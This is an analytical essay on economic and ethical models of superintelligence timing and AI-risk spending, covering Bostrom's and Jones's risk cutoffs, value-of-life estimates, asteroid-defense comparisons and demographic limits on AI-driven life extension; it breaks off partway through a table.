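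Nobody knows which row is right. Gan, whose model builds on the same trade-off, points out that nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces risk. Gan also separates the danger of moving to a stronger AI from the danger of keeping the current one in use, which continues during a pause. Bostrom's formula assumes that all the danger from AI comes at launch. He also tests a version in which ordinary mortality doubles once near-superintelligent systems exist, but this shortens the best pauses only modestly.

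### Who dies while the world waits

The constant hazard in the formula exaggerates the harm of waiting. At 2.5 percent a year, 200 million of the world's eight billion people would die annually. About 62 million actually do (170,000 a day), or 0.78 percent. A constant hazard gets the average remaining lifetime right only by having too many people die early and too few die late. If the formula uses 0.78 percent instead, the best wait when the risk starts at 50 percent lengthens to about 20 years, and the risk at launch falls to 6 percent (own calculations). The death rate among people now alive would rise as they aged, so the best wait under Bostrom's other assumptions is between 9 and 20 years.

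Using an average also obscures a conflict between young and old over when to launch. With the same 50 percent risk and 10 percent progress, a 75-year-old with 12 years left would want to wait about 15 months, while a 20-year-old with 60 years left would want to wait nearly 13 years (own calculations, with a constant hazard for each). Bostrom agrees that the old and the sick should generally prefer earlier dates, and adds that giving priority to the worse off would make the best date earlier.

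Medical progress without superintelligence would make waiting less dangerous for everyone. In one of Bostrom's examples, people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90 percent within five years. They would then be less likely to die during a 50-year delay than they are now during a ten-year one. Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely such cases are, so the waits in the table are based on the assumption that ordinary medicine doesn't improve.

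His more elaborate models also let the pace of safety research change. Until a system capable of becoming superintelligent exists, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. He assumes that safety research speeds up sharply once they have the real system, then slows over the following years. The best plan is then often to build the system quickly and pause for months or a few years before deploying it widely. In one case where the system would be ready in five years, the best launch date is 3.7 years ahead of schedule. If safety research went no faster with the finished system than before it, there would be no special reason to wait until the system is built before pausing.

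### What disappears along with money

Counting life-years removes income from the comparison. A year of life counts the same for a poor farmer as for a rich banker, and nobody has to estimate what either would pay for it. The consumption curvature γ and the value of a life-year, v(c), also drop out of the model. Greater wealth can enter only through the quality weights.

Counting life-years instead of money hardly changes the now-or-never answer at Bostrom's lifespans. With Bostrom's two mortality hazards and Jones's other inputs (γ = 2, growth rising from 2 to 10 percent, and 1 percent net discounting), Jones's formula gives a risk cutoff of 1 − (7/0.035 − 1/0.055) / (7/0.0107 − 1/0.1107), or 72 percent. This assumes that a life-year is worth 6 years of consumption. The cutoff is 74 percent if it is worth 3 and 71 percent if it is worth 12 (own calculations). Most of the gap between 72 percent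 and Bostrom's 97 percent comes from discounting, which Bostrom adds only in later versions.

A model without money can't show how much to spend on safety, because it has no way to compare a year of life with a dollar. It also leaves out the evidence on how people trade risk against other things they want. Bostrom's basic model instead assumes that every year counts equally, so 1,400 years are worth 35 times as much as 40. Under that assumption, people should be equally willing to take or refuse a coin flip that either doubles their remaining life or kills them immediately. Bostrom expects that few would accept such a bet, and he later adds a lifespan curvature that makes extra years worth less as life gets longer.

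Adding up years also ignores who gets them. Bostrom notes that the risk in his model can stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. It is hard to imagine a government defending a launch certain to kill 97 percent of people and give the other 3 percent 1,400 years each, but on that reading the launch would pass the test, because the average would be 42 years, compared with 40 without it.

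### Leaving out future people

Jones's planner counts people who are not yet born, while Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, which counts only effects on people who already exist. Pummer's *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem* illustrates the idea with a button that would create Eve, who would live 60 happy years, without helping or harming anyone else. If nobody presses it, Eve never exists, so she cannot complain. The philosopher Thornley likewise traces the appeal of such views to the fact that declining to create a happy person leaves no existing person worse off.

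Extinction is still a disaster if only people now alive count. *How important is population ethics* (2014) compares saving 100 million people from malaria with averting a 10 percent chance of a nuclear war that would kill all seven billion people then alive. Averting the war saves 700 million lives on average, so it does more good even without counting future generations. Bostrom's model also treats extinction as the death of everyone now alive. It leaves out the loss of everyone who would have lived later, which could be far larger. Bostrom argued in 2003 that if future generations count, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they lower the risk of extinction.

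In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström considers this omission indefensible. He calls Bostrom's statement of his limited perspective a "deniability clause" because it lets Bostrom disown reckless conclusions as mere results of a calculation. He also objects that the model reduces people's interests to their own well-being, when many people, himself included, care about future generations. He guesses that most people would not accept even a 1 percent risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. The guess is not survey evidence, but it is a reasonable challenge to a model that replaces people's stated preferences with a count of years.

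Bostrom openly limits his analysis to "existing people", a phrase in his title, and writes that it "does not on its own imply particular policy recommendations". He replied to similar criticism under the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* by saying he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He regards it as one part of a more complicated ethics, which philosophers can study piece by piece. He also conceded that people might well quote the paper as a general case for speed.

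Another commenter there argued that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled humanity's future on slim chances of immortality. Under that reasoning, a generation with 40 years left should gamble on reaching 1,400 only if the chance of success exceeds about 3 percent, which excludes the slimmest chances. But it should have taken a 1-in-20 chance, and then almost certainly nobody alive today would exist.

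Even people who care mainly about themselves and their families may be willing to give up something for later generations. A reader of the paper proposed testing what happens if they would sacrifice a tenth of their life expectancy. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, they could wait 19.6 years instead of 9.4, and the risk at launch would be 6 percent instead of 19 (own calculation, with life expectancy falling from 910 to about 819 years). A modest concern for the future would therefore justify delaying the launch by another decade, but it would have to be much stronger to justify waiting until the risk was negligible.

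Finally, Häggström thinks that a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone launches superintelligence, and he faults Bostrom for never raising the matter. Bostrom told a commenter with a related worry that a patient considering surgery can use an analysis of the risks and still make the final decision. But a patient can avoid the risks of surgery by declining it, whereas people who objected to a launch would face the same risk as those who wanted it.

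## Can values drawn from small risks be applied to human extinction?

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that someone will develop advanced AI and asks what share of GDP would be worth spending to make extinction less likely. He cannot work this out by counting life-years, so he values lives in dollars. To do that, he has to apply the value of a statistical life (VSL), which economists estimate from small risks to individuals, to an event that would kill everyone at once.

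### From $10 million to a share of GDP

At a VSL of $10 million, a person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent risk of death. That is more than annual American GDP per person, about $85,000. But the payment protects all the years a person has left, perhaps 40 or more, and people could divide it over the years before the danger arrives. Spread over one or two decades, it comes to roughly 5 to 10 percent of income a year.

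A 1 percent risk is large for applying a value of a statistical life (VSL), but not unreasonably so. Spread over ten years, it averages 1 in 1,000 a year, about the largest change in risk that EPA rules typically bring.

Nobody can buy complete safety, so Jones also needs to know what the money achieves. If s is the share of GDP spent on safety, the best s satisfies

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

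Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. Risk is the probability of extinction that remains after the spending. The value of life is what a person's future is worth in years of consumption, which is roughly 180 if a life is valued at $10 million and annual American consumption is about $56,000 per person. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1 percent, which Jones considers cautious, the product of the three terms is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, so spending should be about 1.8 percent of GDP.

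The optimal spending is far higher in Jones's full model. In its baseline, humanity faces a 1 percent risk of extinction ten years from now. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. People will have fewer years left by then, so Jones lowers the value of a life from $10 million to $7.5 million. The best plan is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent.

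The value of life does not explain the jump from 1.8 to 15.8 percent. The full model sets effectiveness at 0.275 instead of 0.01, and neither number comes from data on what safety research has achieved. If spending could remove at most a fifth of the risk, the best share would fall to 5.9 percent.

The best share of GDP to spend still depends a good deal on the VSL, rising from 8.3 percent at $5 million to 20.2 percent at $15 million. Jones's model allows for each further dollar hurting more to give up than the last, so it does not scale up the value placed on small risks in a straight line. Without that allowance, the baseline answer would be 20.8 percent (own calculation from his formula).

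Jones also ran 10 million simulations, varying the risk from 0 to 2 percent, the VSL from $5 million to $15 million, and, over wide ranges, how much spending reduces the risk. The best amount to spend averages 8.1 percent of GDP. It is zero in 33.1 percent of the runs, mostly because the risk is tiny or money does little to reduce it. But 65.1 percent of the runs justify spending at least 1 percent of GDP. Jones told Gilson (2026) that he could not say exactly what the right number is, which seems fair given how widely the results vary.

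### What the United States pays to stop an asteroid

All of these results assume that losing everyone is as bad as the sum of losing each person separately. In *Existential AI risk*, the economist Chevalier (2025) agrees with Jones that society should invest significantly in reducing the danger, but she doubts that this assumption matches what societies have been willing to pay. She tests it on asteroid collisions, a threat that governments already spend money on.

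In 2022, NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into a harmless asteroid and changed its path. The mission, called DART, was part of a planetary defense effort that got seriously under way in 2015. Chevalier works out what the effort implies about the value of an American life:

- An asteroid that could bring down civilization hits about once in 700,000 years. A smaller one that could destroy a city hits about once in 20,000 years, with a 2 percent chance of striking the United States. Together they make a risk of about 2.4 in a million per year.
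- She guesses that the US effort has halved this risk, which is a reduction of 1.2 in 100,000 over ten years.
- For 340 million Americans, that is about 4,100 expected deaths avoided.
- At a generous estimate of $3 billion in total cost, the price is roughly $0.75 million per life.

Jones's figure for the same purpose is $7.5 million, ten times as much. Chevalier estimates that Europe spends about half as much per person as the United States, in line with its lower VSL, and other countries spend almost nothing.

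She acknowledges that her estimate is rough. Most of the uncertainty comes from the guess that the risk has halved. If the effort had removed only 5 percent of the risk, the implied value of a life would match Jones's (own calculation). DART moved an asteroid large enough to destroy a city, but almost 60 percent of the risk she counts comes from much larger asteroids. If the money had halved only the risk from city-killers, the implied value would be about $1.8 million (own calculation: $3 billion ÷ 1,700 deaths avoided).

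Her method also divides total spending by total deaths avoided, which gives an average cost. A VSL should match the cost of the last and most expensive reduction in risk, and she notes that the implied value would rise if each further reduction costs more than the one before. But she counts only ten years of benefits from a reduction she describes as permanent, and counting more years would lower the value. The gap is probably real, but the estimate of its size could easily be several times too large or too small.

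Jones's comparison with Covid-19 also suggests a low figure. The US economy lost nearly 4 percent of GDP as people limited their activity, in a pandemic with a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent. If limiting activity prevented as many deaths as Covid caused, it cost about $1.1 million per death avoided (own calculation: 4 percent × $85,000 ÷ 0.003). Nobody knows how many deaths were prevented, and many of the victims were old, but the pandemic is still weak support for a value of $10 million.

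### Why the spending is so low

Chevalier offers several explanations. People may think extinction is less bad than the sum of individual deaths. Or they may care a great deal about it but be unable to judge very small probabilities, so politicians feel little pressure to spend more. A 2023 survey she cites fits the second explanation better, since 60 percent of American adults rated asteroid defense a top priority for NASA and only 9 percent opposed it.

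Countries also have a reason to let others pay for preventing extinction. People who stayed home during Covid protected themselves first, and a government that buys vaccines can give them to its own citizens first. But a country that prevents extinction protects everyone, including countries that paid nothing. Chevalier expects this free-riding to be worse for AI, because AI also brings immediate profits. If rich countries slowed down for safety, others might speed up to take their business.

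The value of life that the models should use depends on which of these explanations is right. If people value their lives less when everyone would die together, Jones should use a lower value. If voters misjudge the odds or governments free-ride, low spending is a failure to act on what people want, and the value can stay the same. The asteroid budget alone cannot show which explanation is right.

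Solving Jones's formula for other values of life and other risks shows that the choice makes a large difference. Chevalier's $0.75 million corresponds to a VSL of $1 million before Jones's adjustment for the ten-year wait.

| VSL | 1% extinction risk | 5% extinction risk | 10% extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0% of GDP | 8.3% | 15.8% |
| $5 million | 8.3% (Jones) | 25.5% | 32.6% |
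| $10 million | 15.8% (Jones) | 32.6% | 39.5% |
| $15 million | 20.2% (Jones) | 36.7% | 43.4% |

The unmarked entries are this report's calculations. They solve e^(6.93s) = 0.423 × V × R × (1 − s)², where V is the VSL in millions of dollars, R is the risk in percent and s is the share of GDP. The other inputs are Jones's baseline values.

At a 1 percent risk, no spending is worthwhile once the VSL drops below about $2.4 million, and the asteroid figure is well under that. Jones's simulations don't cover this case because they use no value below $5 million. But the formula depends only on the product of V and R, so a tenfold higher risk offsets a tenfold lower value of life. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites, the median answer for existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. Those answers were not limited to the next decade, so the right-hand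 columns may overstate the case for spending. Someone who accepts both Chevalier's value and the researchers' estimates would still have grounds to spend a large share of GDP on safety.

A lower value of life also makes people willing to accept a higher risk of extinction in exchange for AI's benefits. In Jones's earlier model, at a consumption curvature of 2, lowering the value of a life-year from 6 years of consumption to 0.6 would raise the acceptable risk from 4.9 to 23 percent if AI only speeds up growth, and from 29 to 44 percent if it also halves mortality (own calculations).

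### Dying alone and dying with everyone else

Jones (2025) says in a set of slides that if people care only about their own survival, only their total risk of death matters to them, whether it comes from cancer or from AI that would kill everyone else too. Suppose AI removed a 10 percent risk of dying from cancer and added a 5 percent risk of killing everyone. Each person would be safer, even though cancer would have left nine people in ten alive and AI could leave no survivors.

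Bostrom's 97 percent cutoff relies on the same symmetry, so his model would also accept a plan certain to kill 97 percent of people. One objection to his paper is that this plan would still leave 240 million survivors, who could have children and rebuild. Anyone who gives even slight weight to the future should therefore consider a 97 percent risk of extinction worse than this plan, which almost anyone would reject.

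Bostrom has replied that killing people at random may be morally different from allowing technology to advance, even when the numbers match. He adds that the plan leaves the survivors far better off than the dead, which matters to people who care about equal outcomes as well as equal chances. The first reply is about what people may do to each other, so it leaves open whether extinction is a worse outcome. The second gives a reason to prefer a shared fate, but that reason has to outweigh the survival of 240 million people and all their descendants.

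Counting later generations raises the best level of spending and lowers the acceptable risk. Jones tests a modest version that counts a future population only as large as today's. He values each of those lives at twice the remaining life of an average American, because newborns have about twice as many years ahead. This raises the best share of GDP to spend from 15.8 to 29.5 percent. In the simulations, the average share rises from 8.1 to 18.4 percent, and the proportion of runs with no spending falls from 33.1 to 15 percent.

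Growiec and Prettner give another reason why values based on individual choices may be too low. When one person dies, others go on having children, but nothing offsets the death of everyone. They cite evolutionary research which concludes that people should have evolved to fear a risk shared by the whole group more than an equal risk that strikes individuals separately. This theory concerns where preferences come from and doesn't measure how strong they are. Asteroid spending suggests the opposite, though it may be weak evidence.

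Growiec and Prettner suggest accounting for any such extra fear of extinction by raising the discount rate. At a curvature of 1.5, this has almost no effect, since their planner accepts a 0.28 percent risk at discount rates of both 3 and 5 percent. Raising the discount rate works for a danger that continues year after year, but not for a one-time risk at launch. If extinction deserves twice the weight, the acceptable one-time risk should be half as large, or 0.14 percent (own calculation).

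### What others would pay to avoid a catastrophe

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, use the VSL to judge a specific package of measures. It would cost the United States up to $400 billion over a decade and would cover nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI, with AI taking at most $10 billion. They assume that it would lower the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points. The benefit to Americans is then:

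- Lower risk of death for each American: 0.1 × 5/9, or about 0.055 percentage points
- Expected American lives saved, out of 330 million: 181,500
- Value at a VSL of $7 million: $1.27 trillion
- Value after discounting at 7 percent for ten years: $646 billion

About 80 percent of this benefit would go to Americans who are already alive, so the package passes a cost-benefit test without counting benefits to future generations. It also passes narrowly at $100,000 per quality-adjusted life-year, which puts the benefit at $412 billion. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more likely, which would make the benefits over five times the costs. If the VSL were also $11.8 million and the discount rate 3 percent, the benefits would be over 20 times the costs.

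They chose low inputs for the basic case, but its costs still exceed its benefits if the VSL is below about $4.3 million (own calculation: $7 million × 400 ÷ 646). With Chevalier's $0.75 million, the package's benefits would exceed its costs only under the more favorable assumptions of a 0.5 percentage point reduction in risk and a 3 percent discount rate, and then by a ratio of just 1.3 (own calculation). The size of the risk reduction is their own judgment. They argue that the measures would prevent a global catastrophe in at least one of every 1,000 worlds that fit what we know about our own, which is plausible but hard to check.

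Some corrections could raise the estimated benefits. Shulman and Thornley suggest that death in a nuclear winter or an engineered pandemic is worse than death in a car crash, much as the EPA has recommended a higher VSL for cancer. Their estimate also leaves out the benefits to people in other countries and the benefits of preventing smaller catastrophes with the same measures. Sharing the costs among countries would help with the free-riding that worries Chevalier. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures, a program that cost $1 trillion for the same reduction in risk would be too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the cost.

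Growiec and Prettner reach much larger amounts, partly because they value removing the risk completely. With log utility, 30 percent growth and a 3 percent discount rate, their planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year, forever, to eliminate a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction. For a 1 percent risk, the same formula gives 19 percent (own calculation).

The 87.5 percent looks less strange in an economy that grows by 30 percent a year, because people living on an eighth of their income would be back at today's level in about seven years. It also depends less on the value of life than their results for acceptable risk do. Replacing their very high value of a life-year with Jones's 6 years of consumption lowers the amount only to 80 percent (own calculation: 1 − e^(−0.1 × (6 + 0.30/0.03))). People would mostly be paying to protect the enormous wealth that the model predicts.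 If expected growth were also lowered to 1.75 percent, the amount would fall to 48 percent (own calculation). These figures measure what complete safety would be worth, and they don't show that any available research could deliver it.

Martin and Pindyck (2019), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, estimate that avoiding major pandemics, which most people would survive, is worth 10 percent or more of annual consumption. They also use the VSL, but part of their figure reflects the danger of an economic collapse. *Averting Catastrophes that Kill* explains that deaths weigh so heavily in such estimates because people who die lose everything that makes life good, whereas a fall in consumption takes away only part of it, usually from many people.

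In *Averting Catastrophes That Kill*, Martin and Pindyck also warn against judging each catastrophe separately. A society might be willing to give up 10 percent of its consumption to avoid any one of eleven catastrophes, but it cannot pay for all eleven. Each payment leaves people poorer, so the next payment reduces their welfare more. Other dangers also reduce the value of safety from AI, because people saved from AI may die in a pandemic or a war. Jones notes that his model could include such dangers by giving future years less weight, and he expects the effect to be small as long as the other risks of extinction are small.

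## How much longer do the models assume people will live?

In Jones's model, longer life raises the acceptable risk far more than faster growth does, and in Bostrom's basic model longer life is the only benefit. Both authors choose the size of the gain in lifespan themselves. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, suggested that AI could double the human lifespan to about 150 years, which lies between their extremes.

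| Assumption | Life expectancy | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| No change (Jones) | 100 years from birth | Comparison case |
| Mortality hazard halved (Jones) | From 100 to 200 years from birth | An AI that speeds up growth might also cure major diseases |
| 20 extra years (Bostrom) | From 40 to 60 remaining years | Medicine improves but leaves aging itself untreated |
| Lifespan doubled (Amodei) | From about 75 to 150 years from birth | A century of medical progress in 5 to 10 years |
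| Hazard of a healthy 20-year-old for life (Bostrom) | From 40 to 1,400 remaining years | Superintelligence develops rejuvenation therapies |

### The reasons behind the numbers

Jones offers the least support for his figure, a doubling of life expectancy, because he needs it only as an illustration. He reasons that an AI able to raise growth to 10 percent would surely also reduce mortality, and he cites early uses of AI in protein folding, drug discovery and reading medical images. He writes that such an AI might cure cancer and heart disease. He calls the doubling a large change but doesn't estimate how much of it those cures would bring.

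Life tables support the death rate behind Bostrom's 1,400-year life expectancy, but they cannot show that medicine could keep a 90-year-old's risk of dying as low as a 20-year-old's. He bases that assumption on what superintelligence might do, such as regrowing the neurons that Alzheimer's disease destroys.

Amodei expects powerful AI to compress the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. Life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to 75, so he considers another doubling "on trend" for a compressed twenty-first. He adds that humans are clearly not at a theoretical limit, since some drugs lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50 percent and some turtles live for 200 years. He admits that his list of medical forecasts follows no rigorous method. He repeated the forecast at Davos in January 2025, saying that a doubling in 5 to 10 years is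 "not at all crazy" if one believes it would otherwise take 100 years, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans*.

### Why halving mortality doesn't double life

Halving the hazard doubles life expectancy in Jones's model only because his hazard is constant, so a person of 90 can expect to live as many more years as a person of 20. In reality, an adult's hazard rises by roughly 9 percent with each year of age. Demographers call this the Gompertz pattern, after the actuary Benjamin Gompertz, who described it in 1825.

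When the risk of death rises 9 percent with each year of age, it doubles about every eight years (ln 2 / 0.09 = 7.7). If medicine halved that risk at every age, a 70-year-old would have the risk a 62-year-old has now. Halving mortality therefore postpones death by seven or eight years.

HHS estimates that a 40-year-old American has 40.7 years left to live on average. An annual risk of death that starts at 0.14 percent at age 40 and rises by 9 percent a year gives the same figure. Halving that risk at every age raises the average to 48.1 years, a gain of 7.4 (own calculation).

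The same curve implies that 3.3 percent of 40-year-olds reach 100. Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit* cites a 2024 study by the public health researcher S. Jay Olshansky and his colleagues, who expect 3.1 percent of American girls and 1.3 percent of American boys born in 2019 to live that long. The curve is close to these estimates but slightly too high. With a constant hazard of 1 percent a year, 37 percent of people would reach 100, and with half that hazard, 61 percent would. For the American girls, halving the hazard at every age would raise the share from 3.1 to about 18 percent, because it replaces the chance of surviving to any given age with its square root (own calculations).

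Curing particular diseases adds even less than halving all mortality. Cancer causes about a fifth of American deaths. If it caused a fifth at every adult age, eliminating it would add ln(1/0.8) / 0.09, or 2.5 years (own calculation). The gain is probably nearer three, since cancer causes a larger share of deaths in late middle age than among the very old. Heart disease and cancer together cause about two fifths of deaths, and eliminating both would add 5.7 years by the same method. These are the two cures Jones mentions, and they would not bring life expectancy anywhere near 200. Olshansky compares diseases to the moles in a game of Whac-a-Mole, with more coming up, and faster, the longer people live.

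If the risk of death kept rising with age as fast as it does now, even Bostrom's smaller gain of 20 years would require cutting that risk by about 84 percent at every age. Amodei's extra 75 years would require cutting it by a factor of about 850 (own calculations, the second from e^(0.09 × 75)).

Slowing aging would do much more. If the hazard at 40 stayed the same but then rose by 4.5 percent a year instead of 9, a 40-year-old could expect 67 more years instead of 41. Doubling the original 41 years would require the yearly rise to drop to about 3.4 percent (own calculations). If aging stopped altogether, the hazard would be constant and life expectancy would be 1/m, so the formula suits Bostrom's 1,400-year case better than Jones's. The large gains in the table all require a treatment for aging, and curing individual diseases would not be enough to produce them.

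### A smaller gain in Jones's and Bostrom's formulas

Seven or eight years is about a tenth of an American life. Jones's formula can show what happens to the acceptable risk if AI makes life 10 percent longer instead of twice as long. His life expectancy of 100 years becomes 110, so the mortality hazard falls from 1 percent to 1/110, or 0.909 percent. With γ = 2, growth of 10 percent and his other inputs, the result is:

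- Without AI: 325, as before
- With AI: 7/0.01909 − 1/0.11909 = 366.7 − 8.4 = 358.3
- Risk cutoff: 1 − 325/358.3 = 9.3 percent

The cutoff is 9 percent instead of 29 (own calculation). With growth alone and no health gains from AI, it would still be 4.9 percent. The 9 percent figure is rough because the formula still assumes a constant hazard. One could also argue for counting the 7.4-year gain as 18 percent of the 40.7 years that a 40-year-old has left, which would put the cutoff at 12 percent. Either way, the cutoff for halving the mortality that people actually face is less than half of the one in Jones's table.

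The result of Bostrom's now-or-never rule changes even more with the assumed lifespan. If superintelligence added 7.4 years to the 40 that people have left, the highest acceptable risk would be 1 − 40/47.4, or 16 percent, compared with 97 percent for a life of 1,400 years (own calculation).

### Is there a limit to human life?

Olshansky and his colleagues studied death rates from 1990 to 2019 in the eight countries with the highest life expectancy, plus Hong Kong and the United States. During most of the twentieth century, life expectancy in rich countries rose by about three years per decade. Scientific American reports that the gains slowed during the study period everywhere studied except South Korea and Hong Kong. Even in Hong Kong, where people live longest, the researchers expect only 12.8 percent of girls and 4.4 percent of boys born in 2019 to reach 100. They also calculated that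 if the old pace had continued, about one in five Japanese women would now be living past 120, and 6 percent would reach 150.

Forecasts by year of birth also show gains in life expectancy slowing. *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* estimates that life expectancy rose by 0.46 years with each successive birth year from 1900 to 1938. For people born between 1939 and 2000, the forecast gains are 37 to 52 percent smaller, depending on the method. Doubling the future improvement in death rates raises the gain to only 0.32 years per birth year. The earlier gains depended on preventing deaths among the young, and rich countries now have few of those deaths left to prevent.

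This is a serious problem for Amodei's argument from trend. He acknowledges that the last doubling came mostly from preventing deaths in childhood, and that slowing aging is a different biological task. He replies that smooth trends often combine very different components, so human science would probably have found a way to continue this one. But even in the longest-lived populations, life expectancy never rose fast enough to double in a century. *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* (Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues, 2026) quotes an older estimate that women's life expectancy in the record-holding country rose by three months a year for 160 years. A century at that pace adds 25 years (own calculation). If AI delivered the whole century's gain at once, people would live to about 105, and Jones's cutoff would be about 16 percent (own calculation, with life 31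 percent longer).

Bonnet and colleagues are nevertheless more hopeful than Olshansky. They studied 450 regions in 13 Western European countries, with about 400 million inhabitants, between 1992 and 2019. Average gains in life expectancy fell by about half, to 55 days a year for men and 35 for women. In the tenth of regions with the highest life expectancy, however, men still gained 77 days a year in the 2010s and women 44, only moderately less than in the 1990s. If these regions were close to a biological ceiling, their gains should have slowed first, but they slowed the least. Bonnet and colleagues link the slowdown elsewhere to deaths between the ages of 55 and 74, which rose across large parts of Germany and France.

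*Changing life expectancy in European countries 1990–2021* also finds slower progress against heart disease and cancer after 2011, along with rising body weight and little improvement in diet or exercise. Much of the slowdown may therefore be reversible with treatments and habits that already exist. Reversing it would do little to support the models' assumptions, because even the best regions' recent pace adds only 21 years for men and 12 for women over a century (own calculation).

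The more fundamental reply to Olshansky is that his data come from a world without any treatment for aging. Blagosklonny (2021), in *No limit to maximal lifespan in humans*, agrees that maximum lifespan has not risen, but he attributes this to doctors treating one disease at a time, which makes patients live longer while ill. In animals, restricted diets, genetic changes and the drug rapamycin postpone the diseases of old age together and raise maximum lifespan. *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five* cites an experiment in which silencing a single gene nearly doubled the lifespan of worms.

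Animal results show that the pace of aging can be changed. They are poor evidence of how much longer humans could live, because a change that doubles a worm's life of a few weeks may do little in a species that already lives for eighty years. Olshansky and his colleagues call further radical life extension implausible unless new technologies address aging itself, and Bostrom assumes such technologies.

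### What AI has done for medicine so far

AI can help find a drug candidate long before anyone knows whether the drug works, and even a drug that succeeds in trials saves few people until many patients receive it. So far, AI's clearest achievements are at the start of this process. Amodei's main example is AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins and won its creators a Nobel Prize in 2024.

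Shimabukuro (2026) reviews Amodei's forecasts in a June commentary written with ChatGPT's help. He considers the evidence that AI is speeding up research too strong to dismiss as hype, and lists protein modeling, generative chemistry, vaccine design, automated laboratories and better selection of patients for trials. But he finds that clinical evidence doesn't yet support the larger claims, including that most cancer will be eliminated, Alzheimer's prevented and lifespans doubled by about 2028 to 2033. The commentary is weak evidence, but its distinction between faster research and clinical benefit is the right one for these models, because only avoided deaths can lower the mortality hazard.

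Halving the world's death rate would mean preventing about 31 million deaths a year. Even a very successful medicine that prevented 100,000 deaths a year would lower the death rate by only 0.16 percent. If it did so evenly at every age, it would add about a week to life expectancy (own calculation: 0.0016 / 0.09 = 0.018 years).

### Could superintelligence break the trend?

Amodei's best argument is that AI could speed up the major discoveries behind medical progress. He estimates that about one such discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of progress in biology. Researchers could have made many of these discoveries sooner. For example, biologists knew about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, the gene-editing method, in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see its use. He also thinks most such discoveries don't depend on one another, so millions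 of AI systems could pursue many at once and make them at least ten times faster.

If he is right about discoveries, progress speeds up a great deal, but his conclusion about lifespan also assumes that a century of progress by human researchers would add 75 years of life. Bostrom doesn't need that premise, because he assumes that superintelligence could repair an aging body regardless of what human researchers would have achieved by 2100. Nobody has ever had such a treatment, so demographic trends can neither support nor refute his assumption.

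Amodei himself lists obstacles that would remain for a very intelligent researcher: the speed at which cells and animals grow, the poor quality of biological data, the complexity of metabolism and the rules for human trials. He is very skeptical that even powerful AI could achieve a century of progress in one year, since some experiments must follow others. *Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension*, a bioethics paper, doubts all the prominent proposals for extending life indefinitely, including reprogramming adult cells to a younger state. It argues that slowing aging without serious side effects would be exceedingly hard because the body's systems are so interdependent.

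Trials may be a smaller obstacle than they seem for some treatments and a larger one for others. Amodei points out that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect any benefit. Covid vaccines worked well and won approval in nine months. American mortality data support his argument for a treatment that immediately halves the death rate, because a trial could easily detect the benefit. Of 10,000 people aged 70, about 214 would die within a year without the treatment, compared with 108 with it.

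A treatment that halved the speed of aging from then on would eventually do more for people who started it young, but after one year there would be 209 deaths in the trial instead of 214, far too small a difference to detect (own calculations). After ten years the hazard would be 36 percent lower. This is why Amodei thinks the field may most need reliable biological markers of aging, without which researchers would have to wait for people to grow old. He concedes that AI might double the human lifespan within his 5 to 10 years without anyone knowing it yet. Rejuvenation that undid existing damage would show results sooner, so Bostrom's therapies, if they could be invented, might be easier to test than milder ones.

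Bostrom thinks AI that falls short of superintelligence is unlikely to lower death rates quickly, because new treatments must pass trials and then reach enough people to matter.

Doubt about radical life extension affects the two models differently. If there is a 10 percent chance that AI doubles life expectancy and a 90 percent chance that it makes life only 10 percent longer, Jones's cutoff is 11.7 percent, close to the 9.3 percent it would be if the 10 percent gain were certain. In Bostrom's now-or-never rule, a 10 percent chance of 1,400 years and a 90 percent chance of 47.4 give an average of 183 years, so people with 40 years left should accept a risk of up to 78 percent. Even a 1 percent chance of 1,400 years would raise the acceptable risk from 16 to 34 percent (own calculations). A skeptic would have to be almost certain that very long lives are impossible before Bostrom's rule produced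 a low acceptable risk, because the rule gives the thousandth year of life the same weight as the coming year.

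## Is each year of a very long life worth as much as a year today?

Jones values a year of life at about $250,000. At that rate, Bostrom's 1,400 years would be worth $350 million to each person, which almost nobody could pay. An American who consumes $40,000 a year would consume $56 million over 1,400 years, so giving up all of it would cover less than a sixth of that amount (own calculations).

The $250,000 figure comes from small gains in life expectancy. For example, a worker who avoids a 1-in-10,000 risk of losing 40 years gains about a day and a half. Going from 40 years to 1,400 is a gain about 340,000 times as large (own calculation: 1,360 years ÷ 0.004 years).

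### When the risk is large

Jones's utility formula can show where a rate taken from small risks stops being accurate. Suppose someone consumes $40,000 a year, values a year of life at 6 times that, and has a consumption curvature (γ) of 2. They would pay at most 6p/(1 + 6p) of their consumption every year from then on to avoid a one-time risk of death, p. To accept the same risk, they would need a yearly payment of at least 6p/(1 − 7p) of their consumption.

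| Risk of death | Straight-line value, per year | Most they would pay, per year | Least they would accept, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $24 | $24 | $24 |
| 1% | $2,400 | $2,260 | $2,580 |
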